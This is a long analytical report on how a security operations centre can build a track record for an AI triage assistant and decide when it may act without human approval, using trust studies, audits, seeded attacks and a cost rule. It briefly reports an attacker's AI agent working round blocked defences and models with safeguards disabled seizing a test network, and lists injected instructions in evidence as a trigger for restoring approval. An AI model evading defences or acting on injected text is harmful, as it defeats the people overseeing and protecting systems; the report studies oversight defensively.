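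Limiting what the assistant can read can make it useless. The company that Hahn and colleagues studied blocked a tool from fetching internal data, so its analysts had to enter the data by hand. It is often better to control where the data can go. The assistant can have broad access to security logs if the network lets it contact only a short list of outside services, and if a program removes internal names and addresses from whatever it sends them. The SOC should also record every query so that it can work out what the assistant read if something goes wrong.

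### The cost of delay

A real intruder can keep working while a recommendation waits for approval. CrowdStrike found that intruders took an average of 84 minutes to spread beyond the first machine in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*.

AI agents may shorten this further. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an attack that CrowdStrike investigated at an Argentine healthcare organisation. When the organisation's defences blocked the attacker's AI agent, the agent changed tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from a server that controls accounts across the network. But according to Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the hype about AI "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense".

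Criminals have also become faster by dividing up the work. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another that carries out the attack. The security company Mandiant found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to ITmedia's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い* (2026). In the same research, Mandiant found spies who stayed hidden for about 400 days. A few minutes' wait for approval makes almost no difference against them, and the quality of the investigation matters far more.

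The case against a slow boundary is therefore strongest when criminals spread quickly. But the approval step may cause only a small part of the delay. This table shows when a SOC would isolate a laptop if the assistant took three minutes to investigate. The figures are invented, except the 55-minute wait, which is the average Kohgadai's respondents reported.

| What happens to the recommendation | Laptop isolated after |
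|---|---|
| The assistant isolates the laptop itself | 3 minutes |
| It interrupts an analyst, who responds within 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| It waits 55 minutes in the ordinary queue, and the analyst takes 5 | 63 minutes |
| Nobody is on duty until morning | Up to 8 hours |

Asking a person who is ready to answer adds seven minutes, and the SOC still isolates the laptop within the 29-minute average. Waiting in the ordinary queue adds an hour. A SOC that withholds production access therefore needs a way for urgent recommendations to skip the queue, and someone on duty to receive them. Even then, it will sometimes act too late, because 29 minutes is an average and the first alert may come well after the break-in.

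Officials recommend speed as well as human approval of high-impact actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to detect and respond to suspicious activity quickly, and to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. The reported advice is about defence in general and does not cover whether an AI system should do the isolating.

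The NCSC was responding to another AISI test, in which two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong defences, and the researchers had not planted a way in. The faster model took a median of 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automatic protection on its computers but no SOC and nobody to respond to an attack. The researchers had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief warned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable SOC.

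An attack that lasts 15 hours gives an analyst plenty of time to approve an isolation, as long as someone reads the alerts. For attacks that take minutes, a SOC can keep some automatic containment without giving the assistant production access. For example, a fixed program could isolate any laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute, whatever the assistant recommends. The program would need an hourly limit on isolations, because it can also repeat a mistake on every machine, as McAfee's did.

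## How can trust grow while the assistant only recommends?

An assistant without production access still builds a track record, because every alert it investigates tests its judgement. Analysts can learn from that record only if they find out which recommendations were right, and they seldom find out whether a benign verdict was correct. The SOC therefore has to arrange this feedback, and collecting enough cases can take months.

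### What people learn from repeated use

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people work out how reliable a chatbot is by using it several times. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. In their third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the answer that the student was most confidently right about. This table shows how many students who had talked with the model gave up that correct answer:

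| Feedback | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students adjusted to the model's record when they got feedback, but without it they followed a model that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a gap that could be chance). An analyst who never learns what became of the alerts she closed is in the same position as the students without feedback.

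The 67% is also a reason for caution, because a good record made students more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. An assistant's rare mistakes may therefore get harder to catch as its record improves.

Trust started high in these experiments and fell when students saw mistakes. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, students sided with the reliable model in 80% of their first disagreements with it and 95% of their fourth. For the unreliable model, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Analysts may be warier at first, as those at the university SOC were.

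Feedback teaches people how often an assistant is wrong, but it may not help them recognise the next error. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 nurses and physicians reviewed 21 fictional patient cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, despite reporting less trust in them, and rejected 16% of the right ones. Analysts therefore need evidence they can check for each alert, as well as a running score of the assistant's accuracy.

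### Why one error outweighs one success

In Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether they were right. After that, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The paper also describes an older experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Their trust rose gradually while a pump worked and dropped sharply at each of its two faults.

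Some of this imbalance is justified. Suppose an analyst has seen 20 recommendations, 18 of them right, and estimates the assistant's reliability at 90%. One more success would raise her estimate to 90.5% (19 out of 21), while one more failure would lower it to 85.7% (18 out of 21). The failure should move her estimate about nine times as far because she expected a success.

A clearer sign of bias is that people judged the same error by its consequences. Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, but only 3.7 points when they kept that answer. If the assistant marks an attack benign, a SOC should score the failure the same whether or not an analyst caught it.

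Early errors seem to do lasting damage to trust. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, including a wrong answer to the third. Trust fell immediately and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were. In automated driving, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found that the first failure reduced trust the most, and that people usually regained less trust than they had first built up.

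The one study set in a simulated SOC supports the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that early successes led participants to accept the AI's recommendations almost automatically, while early errors left them checking and overriding it long after it had improved. They give no sample size, and not all participants were analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants met errors early.

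Losing trust too readily can also hurt performance. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who saw outcomes generally trusted the AI more as it proved accurate. But after a case where following it had backfired, they trusted it less and did worse on the next case.

These short experiments are not a reliable guide to how trust would develop over a year in a SOC. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last one session. One exception it cites is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

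### Recovering from an error

A SOC should tell analysts in advance to expect mistakes. An assistant that misses only 1% of attacks has a 95% chance of missing at least one attack in 300. Without a warning, analysts may treat the first miss as proof that the assistant is broken. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes studies in which trust fell sharply after visible errors even though the system was performing within its expected range.

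Explaining an error can restore trust, but it can also create more trust than is warranted. In Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues' *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. Han and Ko's *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) followed 294 people through three rounds of investment advice and found that an explanation after an error could raise trust above its starting level.

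Announcing a model update can raise users' trust even when the model hasn't changed. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people classify shapes or animals with an AI that was accurate, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, each group received an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing. The AI was equally accurate in every group, but only the update notice raised trust above its original level.

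Other results are less encouraging. Martell's team tried confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, and user control, and found no difference in how fast trust recovered. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for robots' apologies, denials, promises and explanations.

These experiments mostly measured whether trust came back, but restoring trust is the wrong goal if the fault is still there. Suppose the assistant misses an attack through a Cloudflare tunnel because it searched the wrong log. The SOC should explain the cause, fix it, and test the assistant on new tunnel attacks before telling analysts that the problem is solved. Even if the assistant caught all 20 attacks in a test of 20, its miss rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as 14%.

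### Introducing the assistant in stages

A SOC can show analysts the assistant's work gradually, measuring something different at each stage:

| Stage | When the analyst sees the recommendation | What the SOC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | After she has closed or escalated the alert, if at all | How often the assistant and the analysts are right independently |
| Judging first | After she has recorded her own verdict | Whether she accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice |
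| Advice from the start | With the alert | How often their joint decision is right, using random re-checks |

Seeded cases run through all three.

In shadow mode, the assistant investigates real alerts while the SOC hides the assistant's output from the analysts handling those alerts. When the assistant and an analyst disagree, a senior analyst reinvestigates the alert without knowing who gave which verdict. She also needs to recheck a random sample of alerts that both marked benign, and of alerts that no analyst had time to examine.

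Skipping the alerts on which the analysts and the assistant agree could make the assistant look more accurate than it is. Suppose 300 attacks arrive, and the analysts miss 30 while the assistant misses 15. If the analysts also miss all 15 of the attacks the assistant misses, nobody will review those alerts. The SOC will find the other 285 attacks and conclude that the assistant caught every attack, although it missed 5% of them.

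If an analyst closes an alert that the assistant marked malicious, a program should send it to the senior analyst immediately so that the SOC doesn't ignore an intruder. This doesn't spoil the comparison, because the first analyst's verdict is already on record. Engineers can also fix early faults before they affect anyone's trust, but analysts learn nothing until someone shows them the results, ideally soon after they close each alert.

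In the next stage, analysts investigate a random sample of alerts and commit to a verdict before the recommendation appears. These verdicts serve as the first answers needed for the two reliance measures described earlier. Committing first also lets an analyst compare her reasoning with the assistant's while she still remembers the evidence. But real attacks are too rare to show how she responds when the assistant misses one. A weekly sample of 100 alerts with a 2% base rate contains two attacks on average. If the assistant misses 5% of attacks, the sample will include a missed attack about once every ten weeks.

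Finally, the recommendation appears with the alert, as it would in normal use. A program picks closed alerts at random, and a second analyst investigates them without seeing the assistant's verdict or the first analyst's. Analysts may know that re-checks happen, but they shouldn't know which alerts the program will pick.

Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, which sells AI-assisted monitoring, told PCQuest that reviewing an autonomous system's decisions is especially important in the first 90 to 180 days. Whether that is long enough depends mainly on how many attacks the SOC sees.

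### Why agreement is not accuracy

Once analysts see the assistant's advice from the start, their verdicts can no longer be used to check its accuracy. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict from the assistant, the error looks like a success.

Over-reliance on the assistant makes its record look better, because the tickets count only the misses that analysts catch. Suppose the assistant misses 15 of 300 attacks, and analysts catch 54% of its misses, the rate for planted misses in Bono's phishing trial. They catch eight and close the other seven as harmless. The tickets then show 293 attacks and eight misses, an apparent miss rate of 2.7% instead of 5%. If the analysts accepted every verdict, the tickets would show 285 attacks and no misses.

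Re-checks avoid this only if the second analyst starts from the evidence. If she reads the closed ticket first, the assistant's reasoning in it influences her too.

### How many attacks it takes

A hypothetical SOC receives 1,000 alerts a week, of which 20 (2%) come from attacks. Its analysts want to be reasonably sure that the assistant misses no more than 1% of the alerts that come from attacks.

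If the miss rate is m and each attack is an independent test, the chance of catching all n attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 299 attacks, that chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if the assistant catches all 299, either its miss rate is below 1% or it got a result that had less than a 1-in-20 chance of happening. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The SOC needs about 15 weeks to reach 299 attacks.

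| Time | Attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 | 13.9% |
| 3 weeks | 60 | 4.9% |
| 5 weeks | 100 | 3.0% |
| 15 weeks | 299 | 1.0% |

A flawless first week therefore provides very little evidence. One miss raises the requirement to 473 attacks (about 24 weeks), and two raise it to 628 (about 31 weeks).

A good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of catching 299 attacks in a row. Failing means only that the SOC hasn't yet shown the miss rate to be below 1%, not that the rate is above 1%.

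The calculation also depends on what counts as an attack. If one intruder guessing passwords sets off 200 alerts, those alerts are closer to one test than to 200. If only successful attacks count, collecting 299 of them would take more than a century at the Illinois SOC, which recorded one every four or five months.

### What a random audit can find

The 15-week figure assumes that the SOC knows about every attack, including those the assistant marked benign, which someone has to look for. If the assistant misses 5% of attacks, about one of the week's 20 will be among the roughly 980 alerts it marked benign. Auditing a random 500 of those alerts each week would find about one missed attack every two weeks on average, and none in around 60% of weeks.

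At ten minutes each, those 500 investigations would take 83 hours, about a full working week for two analysts. Even if an audit finds no missed attacks, as many as four could plausibly remain among the 480 alerts that nobody checked. If the assistant caught 19 attacks that week, its miss rate could be as high as 17%.

Audits become more useful as they accumulate, and the SOC can target them better. It might check every benign verdict on administrator accounts and a small random share of the rest. It then has to weight the results to estimate the overall miss rate. If it checks one in 20 of the remaining verdicts, each missed attack it finds among them counts as about 20.

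### Seeded attacks

With 50 seeded attacks a week, the SOC would reach 299 attacks in six weeks instead of 15 weeks, and it would already know the correct answer for each one. SimSpace's *Building Trust Between Human Analysts and AI Agents Through Repeated Exercises* recommends replaying known incidents and adding tests with misleading signals and evasion tactics. SimSpace sells simulated networks for such exercises, but a SOC can run simple exercises itself.

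A seeded attack needs to leave real traces, so it is better to carry out the attack technique on a machine set aside for testing and let the SIEM collect the usual logs. If testers insert only a fake alert, the assistant's searches will find nothing, and the test will mostly measure how the assistant handles missing data. Someone outside the shift should keep a list of the seeded attacks so that a test doesn't turn into a full emergency response.

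The SOC can also use a few seeds to test analysts, by replacing the assistant's verdict with a planted "benign" and recording whether the analyst catches the attack. Ten analysts who each get one a week will produce 100 results in ten weeks. If they accept 46 of the wrong verdicts, the true acceptance rate is probably between 36% and 56%. Because the seeds are on a test machine, a mistake does no harm, and the SOC can reveal the answer as soon as the analyst closes the alert. It should also tell her that the verdict was planted, or she will lose trust in the assistant over an error it didn't make.

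However, an error-free run on seeded attacks is evidence only about similar attacks. Testers choose techniques they know, and 299 cases built from ten templates are closer to ten independent tests than to 299. Few testers will simulate a slow, quiet attack, such as impersonating a finance director for four months. Analysts and the assistant may also recognise seeded attacks more easily than real ones.

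Seeded attacks also change the analysts' job. Fifty seeds a week would raise the share of attacks in the queue from 2% to nearly 7%. This may keep analysts alert, but their results on seeds may then overstate how well they would do without seeding. The SOC should therefore keep separate scores for seeded and real attacks. If the assistant catches every seed while audits keep finding real attacks it missed, the seeds are too easy.

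### Separate records for each kind of alert

Suppose the 299 attacks consist of 270 malware alerts and 29 tunnel alerts, and the assistant catches them all. The combined upper bound on its miss rate is 1%, but the bound for tunnels alone is 9.8%, so the combined figure makes the tunnel record look much stronger than it is.

People make the same mistake without any statistics. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, participants could judge the AI's answers on familiar shapes and animals but not on unfamiliar ones. They used its accuracy on the familiar ones to decide how far to trust it on the rest. Analysts may likewise carry over trust from verdicts on malware to verdicts on tunnels, which are harder to check.

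Keeping a separate record for each kind of alert takes much longer. If the 20 weekly attacks were spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind would need about 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to reach 299. Most SOCs will have to group similar alerts, use seeds for the rare kinds, or accept a looser bound. Ten separate bounds, each 95% reliable, also carry up to a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

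Benign and malicious verdicts also need separate records, because the SOC learns whether they were correct at different speeds. In four weeks, analysts will investigate all of the 80 or so alerts that the assistant marked malicious. Of the roughly 3,920 marked benign, they will know whether the verdict was correct only for those that someone rechecked, so an overall score would consist mostly of untested verdicts.

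An "uncertain" verdict should count as a catch only if an analyst then investigates the alert. The SOC should also track how many verdicts are uncertain, because an assistant that marked every alert uncertain would never miss an attack but would save analysts very little work.

### Why checking repeatedly weakens the bound

Managers will want to check the score every week and stop testing as soon as it is good enough. Doing so gives the assistant extra chances to pass by luck.

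Suppose the SOC first checks after 299 attacks and allows no misses. If the assistant fails, the SOC checks again at 473 attacks in total, allowing one miss, and if it fails again, at 628, allowing two. Each check alone would pass an assistant with a true miss rate of 1% no more than 5% of the time, but that assistant has about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three. Restarting the count after each miss without fixing anything is worse, because the same assistant will eventually catch 299 attacks in a row by luck, after about two years on average.

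The simplest solution is to decide in advance how many checks to make and divide the 5% between them. With two checks at 2.5% each, the assistant would need to catch 368 attacks without a miss to pass the first, which takes over 18 weeks. Other statistical methods allow continuous checking, but they also require more cases. The SOC can still watch for problems every week. If the assistant suddenly misses three attacks in a day, the SOC should investigate without waiting for the planned check.

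### When the record expires

A track record applies only to one version of the assistant under one set of conditions. The ALERT-BENCH results showed that an assistant's miss rate depends heavily on its language model, so a supplier's update could invalidate 15 weeks of evidence. A new prompt can do the same, which means the university tickets processed using analysts' own instructions form several small track records.

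An update may raise analysts' trust in the assistant just when the SOC knows least about it. The participants who heard that their AI had a new model trusted it more than ever, though it was no more accurate than the AI other participants used. When a SOC announces an update, it should tell analysts what has changed and that nobody has yet tested the new version on live alerts.

The SOC can recover part of the record quickly by running the new version on saved cases and examining every verdict that changed. It should hold some cases back, because engineers who adjust the prompt until it passes a fixed set are partly fitting it to that set. Then it can run the new version in shadow mode while analysts keep using the old one. This works only if the supplier still offers the old version. OpenAI has already deprecated GPT-4.5, the February 2025 model that Jones and colleagues used.

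Saved cases help less when attackers adapt. Once intruders learn that the assistant treats a certain kind of tunnel as harmless, they will use it more often. The assistant will still pass every old test while its miss rate on current attacks rises. New software, a different mail provider or a log that stops arriving can also make old results irrelevant, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

No formula gives the expiry date, but one workable rule is to count only the last 26 weeks and restart sooner after any major change. At 20 attacks a week, that window holds 520 attacks, enough to support the 1% bound with one miss but not with two. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version will last for only about 260 attacks, fewer than the 299 needed to support the bound even with no misses.

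## When should the assistant be allowed to act?

Some people think an assistant with a good track record should get production access. Others would keep the action boundary permanently wherever a mistake could do serious harm. A third group thinks SOCs should already have dropped the boundary for fast, reversible containment.

### Three positions

The argument for a temporary boundary is that a SOC withholds access because it doesn't know how reliable the assistant is, and a track record can show that. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* is an opinion article from Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. It describes security teams that start by approving every recommendation, then let the assistant act within set limits on the kinds of alert it has handled accurately. Mohsin and colleagues, who are academics, propose something similar.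 In their example, a new malware detector only monitors until the SOC has confirmed its accuracy.

Exaforce profits when SOCs hand over more work, and its main example, the customer Invisible Technologies, is weak evidence for letting an assistant act. Invisible cut its average investigation time by 95%, but the article gives no error rate and describes no action the product took by itself. Other vendors, such as Dropzone AI, have the opposite interest. Dropzone sells an agent that can't change anything, and one of its vice-presidents told ITPro that SOCs should bring in AI in a controlled way. In Dropzone's own survey, 23% of respondents wanted AI that investigates alone from start to finish, and 22% wanted the same with human approval.

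The best argument for a permanent boundary is that some mistakes would do so much harm that no realistic track record could justify the risk. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues gave the examples of blocking a legitimate partner's domain and isolating a critical server. Yaich and colleagues consider people irreplaceable in critical or ambiguous incidents, where someone has to weigh the damage to the business against the damage from the attack. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an adviser at Splunk, which sells a SIEM, says that an AI system cannot answer to a board or a regulator. He thinks SOCs are unlikely ever to become fully autonomous.

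However, few people explicitly say "never". Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work, and an engineer in Thurner's study ruled out fully automated handling only "as of today". Both statements allow for the boundary to move in the future.

The third position is based on the danger of waiting, since an intruder can spread within half an hour. One analyst told Thurner's team that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong verdict, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The heads of security in the study said the number of alerts makes automation essential. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to automate part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within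 an implausibly short time.

Yaich and colleagues note that many organisations already let intrusion prevention systems isolate computers under predefined conditions. This shows that organisations will accept some wrongful isolations in return for speed. It is not a direct precedent for a language model that makes its own judgement, because intrusion prevention systems follow fixed rules.

The three positions often concern different actions. Someone who would let the assistant lock ordinary accounts automatically may still want a person to decide what to do about a critical server.

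### A rule for one type of action

A SOC can decide each case by comparing what it gains from speed with what it loses through mistakes. Let p be the probability that an action is right, L the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for approval, and C the cost of a wrong action until someone reverses it. The assistant should act without approval when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

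Here is the rule applied to isolating two machines, with invented costs:

| | Staff laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that isolation is right (p) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loss avoided by acting sooner (L) | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of a wrongful isolation (C) | 5 | 1,000 |
| Expected gain, p × L | 19 | 19 |
| Expected cost, (1 − p) × C | 0.25 | 50 |
| Act without approval? | Yes | No |
| Lowest p that would justify it | 20% | 98% |

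The assistant should isolate the laptop but leave the server to a person, even though it is equally reliable on both machines. An attack on a real payment server would probably also do more damage. If acting sooner saved more than about 53 units there, the assistant should isolate the server too.

L is usually much smaller than the total damage from an attack, because it includes only the damage done while the assistant waits for approval. If an analyst on call answers within minutes, L for the laptop might fall from 20 units to 1. The assistant would then need to be right 83% of the time instead of 20%. A SOC that answers urgent requests quickly therefore has less reason to let the assistant act without approval.

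A reversible action can still do a lot of harm before it is reversed. Reconnecting the payment server may take one command, but customers can't pay until someone runs it. At a p of 0.95, the decision would change if the SOC could reverse the mistake fast enough to keep its cost below 380 units. Locking an account until the next day does little harm if its owner is on holiday, but a great deal if she is a doctor on call. A SOC therefore has to apply the rule separately to different groups of machines and accounts.

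The rule also assumes that a human reviewer would stop every wrong action and approve every right one. Suppose tired reviewers would stop only a third of wrongful server isolations. Approval would then prevent about 17 of the 50 units of expected cost, less than the 19 units lost by waiting, so letting the assistant act alone would have the lower expected cost. But the SOC would do better to fix its approval step, which could save much more.

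Finally, the rule treats mistakes as separate events. If an update leads the assistant to isolate 500 laptops in an hour, the harm could be far more than 500 times 5, because the help desk could not reconnect them all quickly. An hourly limit on isolations would cap that harm.

### Why p has to come from the record

Using the assistant's stated confidence as p can reverse the decision if the assistant is even modestly overconfident. Suppose its stated confidence that the payment server needs isolating is 99%. The expected gain would be 19.8 units and the expected cost 10, so the rule would favour acting. If past recommendations made with 99% confidence were right only 91% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, the expected gain would be 18.2 and the expected cost 90, so the rule would favour not acting.

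The assistant's stated confidence can still help if the SOC checks it. The assistant could be allowed to act only on recommendations marked 99%, provided the SOC estimates p from how often past recommendations marked 99% were right.

The record also has to cover the actions the assistant proposes. An assistant can be right that traffic is hostile and still be wrong to propose isolating a machine, because the firewall has already blocked the traffic. While the assistant only recommends, analysts should record whether each proposed action would have been right, separately from whether the verdict was right. They should keep separate records for laptops and servers, since an assistant that has correctly isolated hundreds of laptops may have no information about which systems depend on a payment server.

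For rare actions, the record may never be long enough. Supporting a p of 98% with reasonable confidence takes about 152 correct recommendations in a row. If the assistant proposes isolating a payment server once a month, collecting that many would take more than 12 years, and the supplier would replace the model many times before then. Even someone who sees the boundary as temporary would have to keep it for this action.

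Once the assistant is allowed to take more actions, the SOC will learn of most wrongful isolations through complaints. If the assistant is allowed to close alerts, the SOC still needs to re-check a random sample of the closed ones, or it will not know when p has fallen.

### What should return an action to human approval

Before granting a permission, a SOC should decide what would end it. The trigger should be a drop well below the assistant's usual performance rather than a fall below the break-even probability. If the share of correct laptop isolations fell from 95% to 70%, the rule would still favour automation because the threshold is only 20%, but something would clearly have changed.

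Several other events should also bring back approval, at least until someone has investigated:

- The supplier changes the model, or the SOC changes its instructions, tools or sources of data.
- The assistant reaches its hourly limit on actions.
- A log that it normally uses is missing, or the evidence conflicts.
- The case involves a kind of machine or account that the record doesn't cover.
- Text in the evidence appears to give the assistant instructions.
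- Reversing a mistake takes longer than the SOC assumed, or the cost of a mistake rises, as it might for a shop's servers during a major sale.

The Exaforce article suggests a useful question for suppliers, which is whether the product pauses an action or goes ahead when data is missing. The switch back to requiring approval should be automatic where possible and enforced by the assistant's permissions. Any analyst on shift should also be able to trigger it. Restoring the assistant's permission to act without approval should require the same decision as granting it did.

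### Published scales of autonomy

Mohsin et al. and Yaich et al. both offer scales that a SOC could use to describe how much it allows the assistant to act. The last column shows which levels involve production access.

| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Yaich and colleagues | Production access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | No AI | No |
| 1 | AI scores alerts and recommends actions | Assistant | No |
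| 2 | AI acts after approval | Assistant or Auto-Pilot | Usually |
| 3 | AI acts alone in defined cases, under supervision | Auto-Pilot or Companion | Usually |
| 4 | AI does most of the work, and people audit it | Companion or Operator | Usually |

The levels are less precise than they look. In Mohsin's example of level 2, the system waits for confirmation before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts, which suggests that it isolates ordinary computers without it. It can also dismiss alerts it classifies as false, although analysts are supposed to stay involved. Yaich's Companion reasons alongside an analyst, so it could be at level 3 or 4 without being able to change anything.

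Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the level, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

autonomy = 1 − (weighted complexity + weighted risk) × (1 − trust).

Trust here is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how little uncertainty there is. With equal weights, an assistant that explains itself perfectly, shows no uncertainty and has a performance score of only 0.7 gets a trust score of 0.9. Suppose it has two tasks, each with a complexity of 0.5: isolating a laptop, with a risk of 0.1, and isolating a payment server, with a risk of 1. If complexity and risk each have a weight of 0.5, the formula gives an autonomy of 0.97 for the laptop and 0.93 for the server, both in the range for level 4, the highest.

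In the formula, high trust can cancel out almost any risk, and analysts can come to trust a fluent, overconfident system even if its record is mediocre. The cost rule avoids this because a more damaging mistake always requires a higher p. A SOC can use the levels as a rough description, but it shouldn't use the formula to grant permissions.

Other industries have had trouble with such scales too. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of flight-deck automation, then dropped them because pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. A SOC has the same problem,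 since its assistant might isolate laptops without approval, need approval to disable accounts and have no access to servers. A list of permitted actions describes this better than a single number.

### What analysts prefer

The 720 analysts Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed wanted each task to be either entirely human or fully automated. Tilbury and Flowerday nevertheless advise making changes gradually so that analysts will accept them.

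The two findings are in tension because a gradual transfer seems to require a long period of the shared work that analysts dislike. One solution is to transfer one action at a time, in full. For example, the assistant might take over isolating staff laptops in spring while analysts keep full control of servers and accounts. The SOC still changes slowly, but every analyst knows who is responsible for each action. Analysts still have to judge the assistant's proposals for a period so that it can build a record, but the SOC can tell them how long that period will last.

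Analysts' preferences don't show which arrangement works best. Analysts may dislike the tedium of reviewing an assistant's proposals and still catch errors that would otherwise do harm. Most of the people Thurner's team interviewed preferred assistance to automation. They were talking specifically about language models and had more time to explain their reservations than survey respondents do.

### What happens when the automation fails

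If a SOC gives an action back to its analysts, they need to still be able to perform it. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments on people working with different degrees of automation, in settings such as aviation and process control. More automation generally improved performance while the system worked (average correlation 0.51) but worsened it when the system broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

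The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. The correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, although at most three of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. An assistant that recommends isolating a laptop is already selecting an action, so analysts may get out of practice at making that choice even if the assistant has no production access. Asking them to choose an action before they see the recommendation might keep them in practice.

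Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators found that more automation had no effect on routine performance but improved the operators' awareness of the situation. The effect on performance after a breakdown is largely untested among experts, because only one of these five experiments measured it. That experiment found no effect.

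The experiments also provide little evidence on whether skills fade over years of use. One analyst told Thurner's team that people are already losing the ability to read a paper map, and predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without language models. Nobody in the study had measured such a loss. The Splunk adviser is more hopeful. He writes that junior analysts will start doing higher-level thinking sooner, though he admits the change can be uncomfortable for teams that learned through repetition. He offers no measurements either, and his employer sells tools for SOCs.

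A SOC can measure the effect on its own analysts. The verdicts analysts record in shadow mode show how well each of them works without the assistant. If every analyst then investigates a few seeded cases unaided each month, the SOC can see whether they miss more attacks than they used to. It should also have them practise the actions the assistant has taken over, because an analyst who hasn't isolated a server for a year may have forgotten which other systems depend on it.

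### Who authorises the change

A head of security asked Thurner's team whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor would be responsible for a language model's mistake. The Splunk adviser answers that responsibility stays with the organisation's named leaders, usually the chief information security officer (CISO). This is a sensible default, but the CISO can't make the decision well alone, because different people know the quantities in the rule. The SOC manager can vouch for p, and the team that runs the payment system knows what an hour without it costs.

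It would therefore make sense for the SOC manager to present the record, the owner of the affected systems to accept the consequences of mistakes, and the CISO to sign. A company that monitors other organisations' systems also needs its customer's agreement. One analyst in Thurner's study said that at least two people must approve a new response procedure before his SOC releases it, and letting the assistant act without approval should also require at least two people to agree. The written permission should name the action, the machines it covers, the hourly limit, the version of the assistant, the expiry date and the events that end it early.

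One European practitioner in the study was convinced that no regulations applied, while another thought that regulations ruled out this kind of automation. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.

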